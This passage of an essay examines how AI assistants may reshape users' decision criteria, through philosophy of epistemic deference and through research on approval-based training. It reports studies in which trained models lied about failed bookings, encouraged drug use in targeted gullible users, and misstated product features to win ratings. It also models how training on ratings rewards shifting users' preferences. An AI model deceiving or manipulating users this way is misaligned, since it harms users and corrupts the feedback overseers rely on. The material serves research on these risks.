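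Researchers would have to follow the same person across conversations to find adoption of an assistant's standards in logs. They could pick a standard that an assistant introduced, such as "the first promise wins", and check whether the user later brings it up unprompted in a different kind of case. They would also need a comparison group, since many people would think of that rule themselves.

Neither study could trace whether a standard borrowed from an assistant reappeared in a user's later conversations, largely because both protected users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately. Cheng and colleagues studied histories that spanned years, but participants shared only the labels, so the researchers never received the text. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its study of personal guidance, where it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed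 anyone's mind.

Researchers also have limited access to the data, because companies hold most of it. In a pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford and Oxford on about 250,000 Claude conversations each, from April and May 2026. Such arrangements let outsiders study their own questions, but they still can't tell from a new sample of conversations what happened to a particular user's standards.

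Even complete conversation histories would leave out the judgements people make without consulting an assistant. A user who has learned to settle clashing commitments by asking which promise came first has less reason to consult an assistant about the next clash. When users adopt an assistant's criteria, the logs could therefore show fewer requests for judgement.

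## When it is reasonable to rely on someone else's standards

Long before AI assistants existed, people picked up rules such as "the earlier promise wins" from parents, teachers and friends, and were often better off for it. Philosophers have mostly studied a narrower kind of reliance, in which one person accepts another's answer to a question. Many of their arguments about when that is reasonable also apply to relying on someone else's standards.

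Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that when a doctor has evidence for a diagnosis and the patient has none, the patient can still have good reason to believe the diagnosis if he has good reason to think the doctor has made the necessary inquiries. The patient's reason is about the doctor and doesn't add to the evidence for the diagnosis.

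Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. No single author could have done the experiment, and on such a paper many authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A lay person can put objections to an expert but has to let the expert judge them, and may have to accept that an objection is a bad one "even though it still seems good to him". But a lay person can refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the lay person should suspend judgement if possible.

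Hardwig limits the argument to claims for which there can be evidence, so it doesn't cover how much a tenant should mind a long commute. But it does cover some standards, such as rules of evidence, because Hardwig says lay people lack an expert's evidence and don't fully understand what counts as a good reason in the expert's field.

### Replacing one's own reasons

An *epistemic authority* is someone or something in a much better position than oneself to know about a subject. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

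On one view, called *preemption*, an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than being added to them. For example, a driver in a hurry who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows about the hurry but doesn't weigh it against the law. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends a version for beliefs.

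Zagzebski gives two grounds for treating someone as an authority. A person may conscientiously judge that they are more likely to form true beliefs by following the authority than by working things out alone. Or they may judge that the beliefs they get from the authority are more likely to survive their own careful reflection. Zagzebski mentions satellite navigation as an example of an authority that isn't a person.

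The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a user and an assistant each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about tenancy law. The assistant gets 90 right, the user gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the assistant will be right on 27 of them. A user who always accepts the assistant's answer scores 90. A user who overrules the assistant on a third of the disagreements, with no idea which ones it got wrong, loses nine right answers, gains two or three, and scores about 83.

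Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to make the same point. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People predict green on three quarters of the trials, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objects that a user who disagrees with an authority can suspend judgement and so avoid some false beliefs, an option that an investor deciding whether to sell a share does not have. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also recommend suspending judgement, and that people do better by following that recommendation too. But she accepts that someone who minds false beliefs much more than missed truths might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

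### Weighing the authority's view

Lackey rejects preemption. On her *total evidence* view, an expert's opinion is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, as a juror weighs the testimony of an expert witness. People who weigh evidence this way can still follow an authority every time, if they give its opinion enough weight. The track-record argument therefore doesn't show that they should set their other reasons aside.

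Lackey also argues that people can do better than always following an authority, by following it except when its answer is highly doubtful. In the tenancy example, this works if the user is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the assistant. A user who overrules it on four questions, and is right about three of them, scores 92 instead of 90.

Defenders of preemption can accept some exceptions. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and says the patient may then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the order seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows, so the patient must be weighing the doctor's word against other evidence. Jäger reports a partial answer from Thomas Grundmann, a defender of preemption, who says lay people can use evidence from outside the field, such as a logical mistake, a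 conflict with another discipline or disagreement among authorities. Seeming absurd isn't enough reason to reject a judgement, because some outrageous expert judgements are true, as *Preemptive Authority* points out.

Of Lackey's objections, the one about communities matters most for the adoption of standards. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection better than ideas of their own would. That judgment may well be correct, because the group supplied the beliefs the person uses to reflect. Lackey also points out that a person who has relied entirely on an authority has had no need to gather other evidence, so they have little to go on if they come to reject that authority.

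Jäger argues more moderately that setting aside one's own reasons may be sensible for someone who knows nothing about a subject and has access to a highly reliable authority, but that it is a poor general rule because authorities can overlook things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and flew off without explaining. Following the instructor was probably wise, since he knew the route by heart, but it taught Bocheński little about how to plan the next flight.

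### When the authority is an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that these objections to preemption are even stronger for AI. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. A 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues, cited by Alnasser and colleagues, found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. Lange adds that AI failures are harder to spot because the systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt and often give no reasons.

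Lange therefore proposes that users defer to a reliable system by default but hold back, or reconsider, in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord can keep the deposit to pay for repainting a stained wall. The tenant should hold back from relying on the answer if the assistant knows mainly another country's law, if it has misstated legal deadlines before, or if a tenants' advice service disagrees. The same applies if the tenant has a photograph the assistant hasn't seen that shows the stain was there on the day they moved in.

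Lange calls this a total evidence view. In ordinary cases, though, the user defers, so in practice the view is closer to preemption with exceptions than to Lackey's constant weighing. This makes it easier to follow, because nobody has time to weigh everything an assistant tells them.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this default, which are a record of sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some medical imaging systems come close because they do one narrow job, have passed rigorous clinical tests, and let doctors question odd results. A general assistant that became far more accurate would still meet only one of the three conditions.

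Some of Lange's argument fits an image classifier better than a conversational assistant, which can explain its answers and express doubt. But an assistant can explain things clearly, listen well and take people's concerns seriously while still being wrong. Lackey says people can recognize these qualities in experts even when they can't tell which expert is more reliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback found an assistant that was always wrong at least as persuasive as one that was always right.

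The exceptions also depend on the user's own standards. The tenant has to recognise a recurring error, know which other advisers are reliable and realise that the photograph matters. If the tenant has learned all of this from the assistant, they may never notice that an exception applies.

### From verdicts to standards

The track-record argument extends easily from verdicts to standards. If an apprentice baker would spoil less dough by using the master's test for when it is ready than by relying on hunches, the apprentice should use the test and ignore the hunches. The test is much like a strategy, and *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Zagzebski's book of that name, notes that for her even a strategy can be an authority.

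An apprentice who adopts the test, instead of asking the master each time, can also keep using it after the master retires. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz describes authorities in general as people who give others access to a practice that those others lack the expertise to enter alone. According to Jäger, Popowicz has also defended a form of preemption for lay people's views about how to form beliefs. On such a view, a beginner should replace their own methods, as well as their answers, with the authority's.

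Relying on someone else's standards seems reasonable when a beginner has no method worth keeping. Someone planning a diet for the first time may have only a vague idea that protein is good and fat is bad. If an assistant teaches them to look at a whole week's meals instead of judging each food separately, they lose very little and gain a better standard.

Jäger describes another way to learn standards from an authority. *Socratic* authorities help people see which of their reasons are good and how much each should count, even if they have no answer to pass on. Jäger argues that this gives people understanding, which they don't get by replacing their reasons with the authority's conclusion. Their standards then come partly from the authority, but they know why they hold them.

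The apprentice baker can also adopt the master's test completely and still find out if it is wrong, because a bad test produces flat bread, and customers will complain even if the master doesn't. But someone who learns from an assistant what makes a good cover letter may send out 30 applications and never hear why the employers rejected them.

### Losing the independent check

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's outputs have a serious flaw, and that a user with independent standards catches 60% of these flaws while a user who judges by the assistant's standards catches 10%. In 100 outputs, the first user misses 8 of the 20 flawed ones and the second misses 18. Relying on the assistant's standards therefore more than doubles the number of undetected flaws, even though the assistant makes no more mistakes.

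These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

undetected flaws = *f* × (1 − *c*)

Here *f* is the share of outputs with a flaw and *c* is the share of flaws that the user catches. If *c* is 10%, *f* would have to fall from 20% to about 8.9% for the user to be as well protected as the independent user, so an assistant that makes half as many mistakes would not quite make up for the lost check.

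A user who has adopted an assistant's standards can still catch some of its mistakes, because assistants don't always meet their own standards. A user who has learned from an assistant to check that quotations are genuine can catch it inventing one. But the user can't catch a mistake that the standard allows. If the user and the assistant both treat any claim supported by a study as proven, they will both accept a claim that rests on one bad study.

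Losing the check also makes the assistant seem more reliable. The independent user has found 12 flaws in 100 outputs and knows to be careful. The other user has found 2, and could reasonably conclude that the assistant is right 98% of the time. Lange's exception for recurring errors is of little use to someone who doesn't see them.

Independent standards are worth keeping only if they are reasonably good. A beginner who catches 5% of the flaws misses 19 of the 20 flawed outputs in every 100, and would do slightly better with the assistant's standards. Independent users can also reject good answers. If the user who catches 12 flaws also wrongly rejects a quarter of the 80 sound outputs, they lose 20 good answers. Switching to the assistant's standards might save those 20 but let 10 more flaws through, which could be reasonable for film recommendations but a terrible choice for drug doses.

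A person can also adopt a standard and still check it. The dieter could plan meals by the assistant's standards and have a doctor order a blood test after three months. Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it appears, because similar training may have given both assistants similar standards.

### Deferring on moral questions

Moral standards are harder to check than a diet. Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, argues that experts are easiest to identify when people can independently check who gets things right, and that no such check exists for moral expertise. If two advisers disagree about whether it is wrong to miss a friend's wedding for work, nobody can wait and see who was right. The friend's reaction is evidence of how much the absence hurt, but not of whether the user had a duty to go.

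Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice because people's own moral thinking is often biased in their favour. Someone who suspects this and keeps deliberating may only find better excuses, so Sliwa thinks advice is useful partly because it ends the deliberation. In Lackey's example of the same problem, a person who knows they often miss sexism would be unwise to weigh a perceptive colleague's opinion against their own, because their way of weighing may be sexist too.

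A user's bias is a good reason to consult someone who doesn't share it, but a much weaker reason to consult an assistant that tends to take the user's side. The user in the wedding example hopes to hear that the trip is fine, and a sycophantic assistant can end the deliberation where the user's bias would have.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a different reason for caution, which applies even when the adviser is perfectly reliable. She argues that morality requires people to understand why an act is right as well as to do it. This understanding lets them explain the reasons in their own words and work out what would follow if the facts were different, which someone who merely accepts the adviser's verdict can't do. Zagzebski defends taking moral beliefs on authority, but she agrees that testimony can't supply moral understanding, although other people can help someone reach it. She and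 Hills therefore disagree mainly about whether deference is enough.

This debate is mostly about verdicts, but Hills's position implies that adopting a criterion can be better than deferring on an answer. A user who accepts only that it is fine to miss the wedding learns nothing for the next clash between friends and work. They would come closer to what Hills wants by adopting the rule that the earlier promise wins, provided they can say why promises matter and when a later one should take priority. A user who applies the rule mechanically, and misses a friend's funeral because of an earlier promise to play tennis, has adopted it without understanding it.

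People who disagree about moral conclusions can still agree about which considerations matter. Lackey uses abortion as an example. People disagree about whether it is wrong, but most accept that the mother's rights and the status of the fetus are central. An assistant might therefore be a useful guide to the arguments even if nobody can establish that it is an expert on the answers. But even a guide that recommends nothing can temporarily shift people's priorities, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

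### Ready-made values

Nguyen's account of value capture explains what people gain and lose by taking on values without adapting them. He describes research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on rankings of American law schools. Before a magazine began publishing the rankings, students often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because some schools trained corporate lawyers and others emphasised research or social activism. Afterwards, most students seemed to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them.

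A value like this is clear, lets people see how well they are doing, and is easy to justify to others. Nguyen compares adopting one to buying clothes off the rack, which is quick but gives up a close fit. He thinks value capture is not always wrong, but that people tend to notice its benefits more than its drawbacks.

Fit matters because people often learn which values suit them by living with them. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out goals and learn from whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. When he looked instead for elegant routes and tried to climb them with as much control as possible, he came home feeling restored.

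Metrics are hard to adjust in this way because institutions need them to mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen illustrates this with two measures of land. A hide, once used in England, was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a dry place. Only people who knew the area could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant administrator can use it more easily, but it is a worse guide to what the land can support.

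An assistant is more flexible than a fixed measure like the acre. A user can't change how a fitness tracker counts steps, but can tell an assistant that being fit means being able to carry a child upstairs, and the assistant can work with that. It could also help with the kind of search Nguyen recommends. For instance, if someone dreads every climbing session, it could suggest other ways to climb. In this respect it is more like the friend who introduced Nguyen to jazz. She told him what she found thrilling in a live improvisation, and he developed his own tastes from there.

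But an assistant can tailor its words to a user without tailoring the standard. The assistant in the investing experiment used people's own values to argue for a ranking chosen in advance, and the models that booked hotel rooms for an unknown traveller fell back on default weights. Someone who hears a default standard described in their own words may be less likely to notice that it needs adjusting than someone who looks at a step count. This is consistent with Nguyen's definition, in which captured values are only *typically* simplified, standardised or numerical.

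Nguyen also explains why people trust numbers too readily, and part of the explanation applies to assistants. People are more inclined to believe things that are easy to process, even when the ease comes from repetition or a more legible font, and a well-phrased standard from an assistant is easy to process.

An assistant that found a standard that really suited the user would be a harder case for Nguyen. His main argument for people shaping their own values is that doing so produces values that fit them. If an assistant could produce a better fit, this argument would favour accepting its help. Nguyen is undecided about whether people should take part in forming their values whatever the result, partly because so many values come from other people anyway. For now, an assistant still depends on the user to notice and report that a goal has become boring or stressful.

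### If there was nothing to preserve

People form many of their criteria while choosing, so a user who adopts an assistant's criteria sometimes had none of their own to lose. For example, a user who had never thought about commuting before asking for help has not lost a settled view of how much it matters.

However, a user who doesn't yet have a standard of their own can still lose the chance to form one. Nguyen's definition of value capture includes people who are still working out what they value and use a ready-made value as a shortcut. It doesn't assume that people start with a complete set of values or that real values have to come from within. The friend who taught Nguyen about jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued exactly what she did.

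In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone with an addiction may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire, while another person may be content to want it. On this approach, a preference is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection, wherever it came from. A tenant who got the idea of a 40-minute limit from an assistant has made it their own if they think about it and are glad to choose flats that way.

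Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences shows why endorsement may not be enough. In the fable that gave his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox could sincerely endorse its preference not to eat them, but it has that preference only because the grapes are out of reach. Elster distinguishes such cases from deliberately learning to be content with what one has.

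Something similar could happen to a user who relies on an assistant to choose flats. The assistant can compare rents and travel times, but it may have little information about whether the neighbours talk to each other or how a street feels at night. After a few weeks, the user may stop caring about these things because they never come up in the comparisons. If asked, the user may sincerely say that rent and travel time are all that matter in a flat.

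Asking this user to reflect harder might not help, because the assistant's comparisons have shaped what they think about when they reflect. Reflection may fail to help someone in Lackey's closed community for the same reason. A better test is to give the user an experience that the comparisons left out. For example, they could spend an evening on a street the assistant ranked low and see whether they still want the flat with the shorter commute.

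## How training on user approval can reward shifting users' criteria

A tenant may stop caring how a street feels at night because an assistant's comparisons never mention it. The tenant is then easier to please, since the flats the assistant recommends meet all their remaining criteria. If developers train the assistant on this tenant's ratings, they reward it for narrowing the tenant's criteria.

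Developers who train a model on user ratings adjust it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. Users rate a reply after reading it, so if the reply has changed their criteria, the rating reflects the new criteria. Training can then favour a reply that changed the user's criteria over one that did what the user originally wanted.

Suppose a tenant choosing a flat gives the street a weight of 0.75 and travel time a weight of 0.25. The assistant has excellent timetable data but knows little about streets. In Reply 1, it suggests which streets to visit in the evening and gives rough travel times. In Reply 2, it ranks the flats by exact travel time and adds that people soon stop noticing their street but never get used to a long commute.

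| Reply | Help with streets | Help with travel time | Value on the initial weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Reply 1 does not change the tenant's weights. Reply 2 persuades the tenant to give the street a weight of only 0.125, so it gets 0.9. The developers' records contain the 0.7 and the 0.9 but not the 0.4, so training favours reply 2. This can happen without anyone intending manipulation or the model planning to influence anyone.

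One message is unlikely to change a person's weights that much, but reply 2 would be rated above reply 1 if the weight on the street fell below 0.375. To get the higher average rating, reply 2 also has to change the weights of enough tenants. If a share *p* of them change their weights and rate it at 0.9, and the rest rate it at 0.4, its average rating is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is above reply 1's 0.7 only if *p* is above 0.6. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would get even higher ratings by giving reply 2 to the tenants whose weights it would change and reply 1 to everyone else.

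The ratings would look the same if reply 2 were right about commuting and the tenant had learned something useful. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by penalising every reply that changes a user's criteria.

### How strongly training responds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training with a second model that predicts people's ratings. In the idealised version:

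share of a reply after training ∝ share before × e^(β × rating)

β measures how strongly training favours high ratings over keeping the model close to what it was. If the assistant gave reply 2 a fifth of the time before training and reply 1 the rest of the time, then after training it would give reply 2 about 40% of the time with a β of 5, 65% with 10 and 93% with 20.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a type of reply becomes more common whenever its average value of e^(β × rating) is higher than that of the other replies. They apply this to agreement with users' false beliefs, but the proof covers any type of reply, including those that change users' criteria. The proof also shows that this training only amplifies what the model already does sometimes, so a model that never produced anything like reply 2 would not learn it this way.

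### Whose criteria should count

If a person's criteria can change, developers have to decide which ones the assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this choice formally. Researchers commonly represent a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system acts, its situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. They write θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *s* for the situation. Each action *a* can affect both:

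(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) → (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁)

The same step can now get different scores from different states of mind, so "maximise the reward" no longer has a single meaning. Over H steps, the system could maximise any of these totals:

- initial criteria: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- current criteria: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- final criteria: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Carroll and colleagues test these objectives with the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first conspiracy video scores −100 by the criteria he holds at the time, but it also converts him, so each later one scores +100. Three videos total +100, so a system that maximises Bob's current criteria at each step will convert him if it plans over three or more steps. Judging by his final criteria is worse, because the converted Bob's criteria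 then apply even to the first video. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to this objective, since raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them.

Initial criteria protect Bob only if he starts out sceptical. If he already believes the theories, the system will try to keep him convinced, and to persuade him again if he changes his mind. Collecting his preferences again every few months may not help, because a converted Bob will ask for more of the same. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends this worry to whole populations. In its simulations, a feedback loop between people and models made knowledge and values less diverse. Real ChatGPT conversations lost some conceptual diversity around the release of new models, which the paper treats as partial support for the hypothesis.

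A system that follows people's initial criteria can even push them away from those criteria. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable throughout.

Carroll and colleagues also compare five less obvious objectives.

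| Objective | Criteria that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those criteria |
| Constrained | Current ones, if they develop exactly as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately |
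| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to hold | Often allows only inaction |

If the system maximised Bob's current criteria, optimising only one step ahead would protect him from conversion, because converting him raises the system's reward only later. But clickbait raises reward immediately, and users lose trust in the recommendations only over a longer period. Changing how far ahead a system optimises therefore removes some incentives to influence people and adds others.

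The mathematics also can't show whether an influence is bad. If the example involved piano practice, which Bob hates at first and is later glad of, instead of conspiracy videos, the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either make difficult judgements about which influences are acceptable or settle for a system that does very little.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the second option. They point out that inaction always satisfies the last objective in the table, so a system that followed that objective would often do nothing. They accept that assistants will shape preferences and propose limits on how they do so. For example, a system should not increase the conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should still endorse what happened in hindsight.

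The second limit brings back part of the problem, because the person judges in hindsight by the criteria they ended up with. The tenant who gave reply 2 a 0.9 would endorse it. Kanwal and Tran combine this test with others, including limits on manipulation, but their theory is a sketch, and they have not trained a system on it.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what models learn from approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

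Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, if they were likely to reward it for that. In the drug and theft conversations, the researchers varied how many simulated users were easily led. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background, and it gave the others appropriate advice. It behaved like the assistant in the flat example that can tell which tenants reply 2 will work on.

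Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler harmful behavior instead. For instance, it stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem.

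Most of these behaviours exploited criteria users already had. Someone who wants encouragement to use drugs doesn't need new criteria to give that encouragement a thumbs up, and the traveller with no ticket is simply wrong about the booking. The closest match to the rating loop was a task in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to play down the risks, users went ahead, and their experience led them to give higher ratings later. But the researchers designed the simulation so that the harmful choice felt good, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

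Newer methods train over whole conversations, so influencing a user early can raise the ratings of more later turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants to maximise a simulated user's average rating across all turns, much like the objective that judges by current criteria. It evaluates the assistants on separate tasks, using fixed checklists of 10 to 12 requirements each. Because conversations can't change these checklists, they can measure whether an assistant got better at meeting the listed requirements, but they don't measure whether it also learned to change what users want.

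### Real approval and real outcomes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of Llama on approval from real users. The sign of approval was the heart emoji that people can add to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained Llama to score well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety.

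Researchers compared three versions of the model with users, each on at least a million prompts. Giving heart reactions a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases. The replies became more bubbly, and with too much weight on hearts the model began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

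A warmer tone may be harmful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief. But users can like a cheerful goodbye without changing their criteria, and Han and colleagues did not measure what users cared about before or after.

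One remedy is to collect ratings after users have seen the outcome of their decision. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until they would have been better off buying nothing. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K, when none did. When customers instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

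Hindsight works here because the customer's requirement stays the same and only the belief about the television is wrong. An assistant that had persuaded the customer not to care about 8K would get a good rating both before and after delivery. Similarly, the tenant might still give reply 2 a 0.9 after a month in the new flat. Delaying the rating would help if lonely evenings on a dull street brought the old criteria back, so it would probably detect shallow changes better than deep ones.

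### Flattery is a different problem

Researchers have studied whether training rewards flattery much more than whether it rewards shifting users' criteria, and the evidence that ratings cause flattery is mixed. Shapira and colleagues used several public reward models to score replies to prompts in which a user stated or implied something false. On about 30 to 40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the user. Selecting high-scoring replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

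*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In many cases the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

A more worrying result concerns users' mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. For these, the difference was 23.4 points in a collection where people judged replies to their own messages on a public website, but −2.3 points in one that recruited raters from five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the rater also wrote the prompt. That would fit these results, although the collections also differ in other ways.

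*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. After the models had learned to imitate example replies, but before preference training, their scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The result may not apply to larger models. Some of the example replies also came from commercial models that had themselves learned from preferences, so ratings could have indirectly influenced the three models before their own preference training.

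Even clear evidence that ratings produce flattery wouldn't show that they produce changes in criteria. Flattery can work against such changes, because a flattering assistant gets approval by agreeing with the standards a user already has. In the experiments on everyday decisions, the more sycophantic assistant left people closer to their starting point. Flattery is also easier to learn, since it earns approval within a single reply and works on many users. A change in someone's criteria is harder to produce and may fade before it affects a rating. Training will tend to produce the easier behavior first, which is a reason to doubt that training on ratings already does much to shift users' criteria.

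The claim that deployed assistants have learned to shift users' criteria is therefore still a hypothesis, though parts of it have support. Conversations with commercial assistants have temporarily shifted people's value priorities, and users gave unusually high approval to conversations that could distort their judgement. We still lack evidence that replies earn higher ratings *because* they change criteria, or that training on those ratings makes such replies more common.

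An experiment like Meta's could test for both. Researchers would measure how much weight people give each criterion, randomly assign them a version of the model with more or less training on user approval, and measure again some weeks later. They could also ask people to write down their criteria before a conversation, then score each reply by those criteria as well as by the user's rating. This would flag a reply that scored 0.4 on the written criteria and 0.9 on the user's rating, but someone would still have to decide whether the user had been misled or had learned something.

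### Principles and other graders

Developers use expert raters, automated graders and written principles as well as users' ratings. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a method in which a model criticises and compares replies according to a set of principles, and developers train the assistant on those judgements.

This weakens the rating loop considerably. A grader that works from fixed principles can give reply 2 a low score for dismissing what the tenant asked about, even if the tenant is pleased with it. An outside grader is also harder for the model to target. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, whereas it learns a lot about the user from a conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile of the user made all 14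 models they tested agree inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 percentage points.

But a principle can reward approval-seeking without mentioning it. In a further experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into instructions for an automated grader. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the grading instructions for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on each set of instructions and, for comparison, on a set that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and the difference grew steadily during training. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to increase such agreement, while values picked at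 random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment doesn't show how often well-meant principles have this effect.

General principles may not solve this problem either. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, a standard of helpful, honest and harmless replies did little to discourage disempowering ones. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a vetoing model that worked from a list of principles was also only a partial defence. A grader can miss a change of criteria because it usually sees only one conversation, where a user who has changed their mind for good reasons looks much like one who has been worn down.

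User approval can also influence a chatbot after training, when a company chooses which version to release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, predicted hearts correlated strongly (0.95) with the hearts users gave. Han and colleagues suggest using these predictions, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. A company that trained only on written principles but released whichever version users liked best would still be selecting for approval, although far more weakly than if it trained on millions of individual ratings.

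Fixed principles solve only part of the tenant's problem. They stop the tenant's changed criteria from feeding back into training, because the grader's standard stays the same whatever the tenant comes to want. But whoever wrote the principles set that standard. If it favours exact, well-sourced answers, the grader may score reply 2 higher for its precise travel times, even if the tenant's criteria haven't changed.

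## How an assistant can help without replacing the user's criteria

An assistant can advise people by their own standards, but it first has to find out what those standards are. Suppose a hospital nurse asks an assistant whether to accept an offer from a private clinic. A weak reply would be "Take it. The pay is better and so are your chances of promotion, and that's what counts at this stage of your career." Here the assistant adds promotion as a criterion, though the nurse never mentioned it, gives promotion and pay most of the weight, and presents this weighting as a fact about careers.

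A better conversation starts with what the nurse wants from a job and leaves her with a standard she can reuse or change without the assistant.

### Asking before advising

The assistant could begin by asking, "What would make a job better than the one you have, and what would you refuse?" The nurse answers that she wants free evenings with her children and more money, in that order, and won't work weekends. She has stated two criteria, a rough weighting and a limit before the assistant has suggested any. An open question is safer here than a list, because if the assistant had asked her to rank pay, promotion and prestige, she would probably have done so and might never have mentioned wanting free evenings.

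In 2021, before ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that *cognitive forcing functions*, features that prompt people to examine an AI's advice before they accept it, can reduce overreliance. In early experiments of this kind, people doing simple tasks tended to prefer the systems that took less effort to use.

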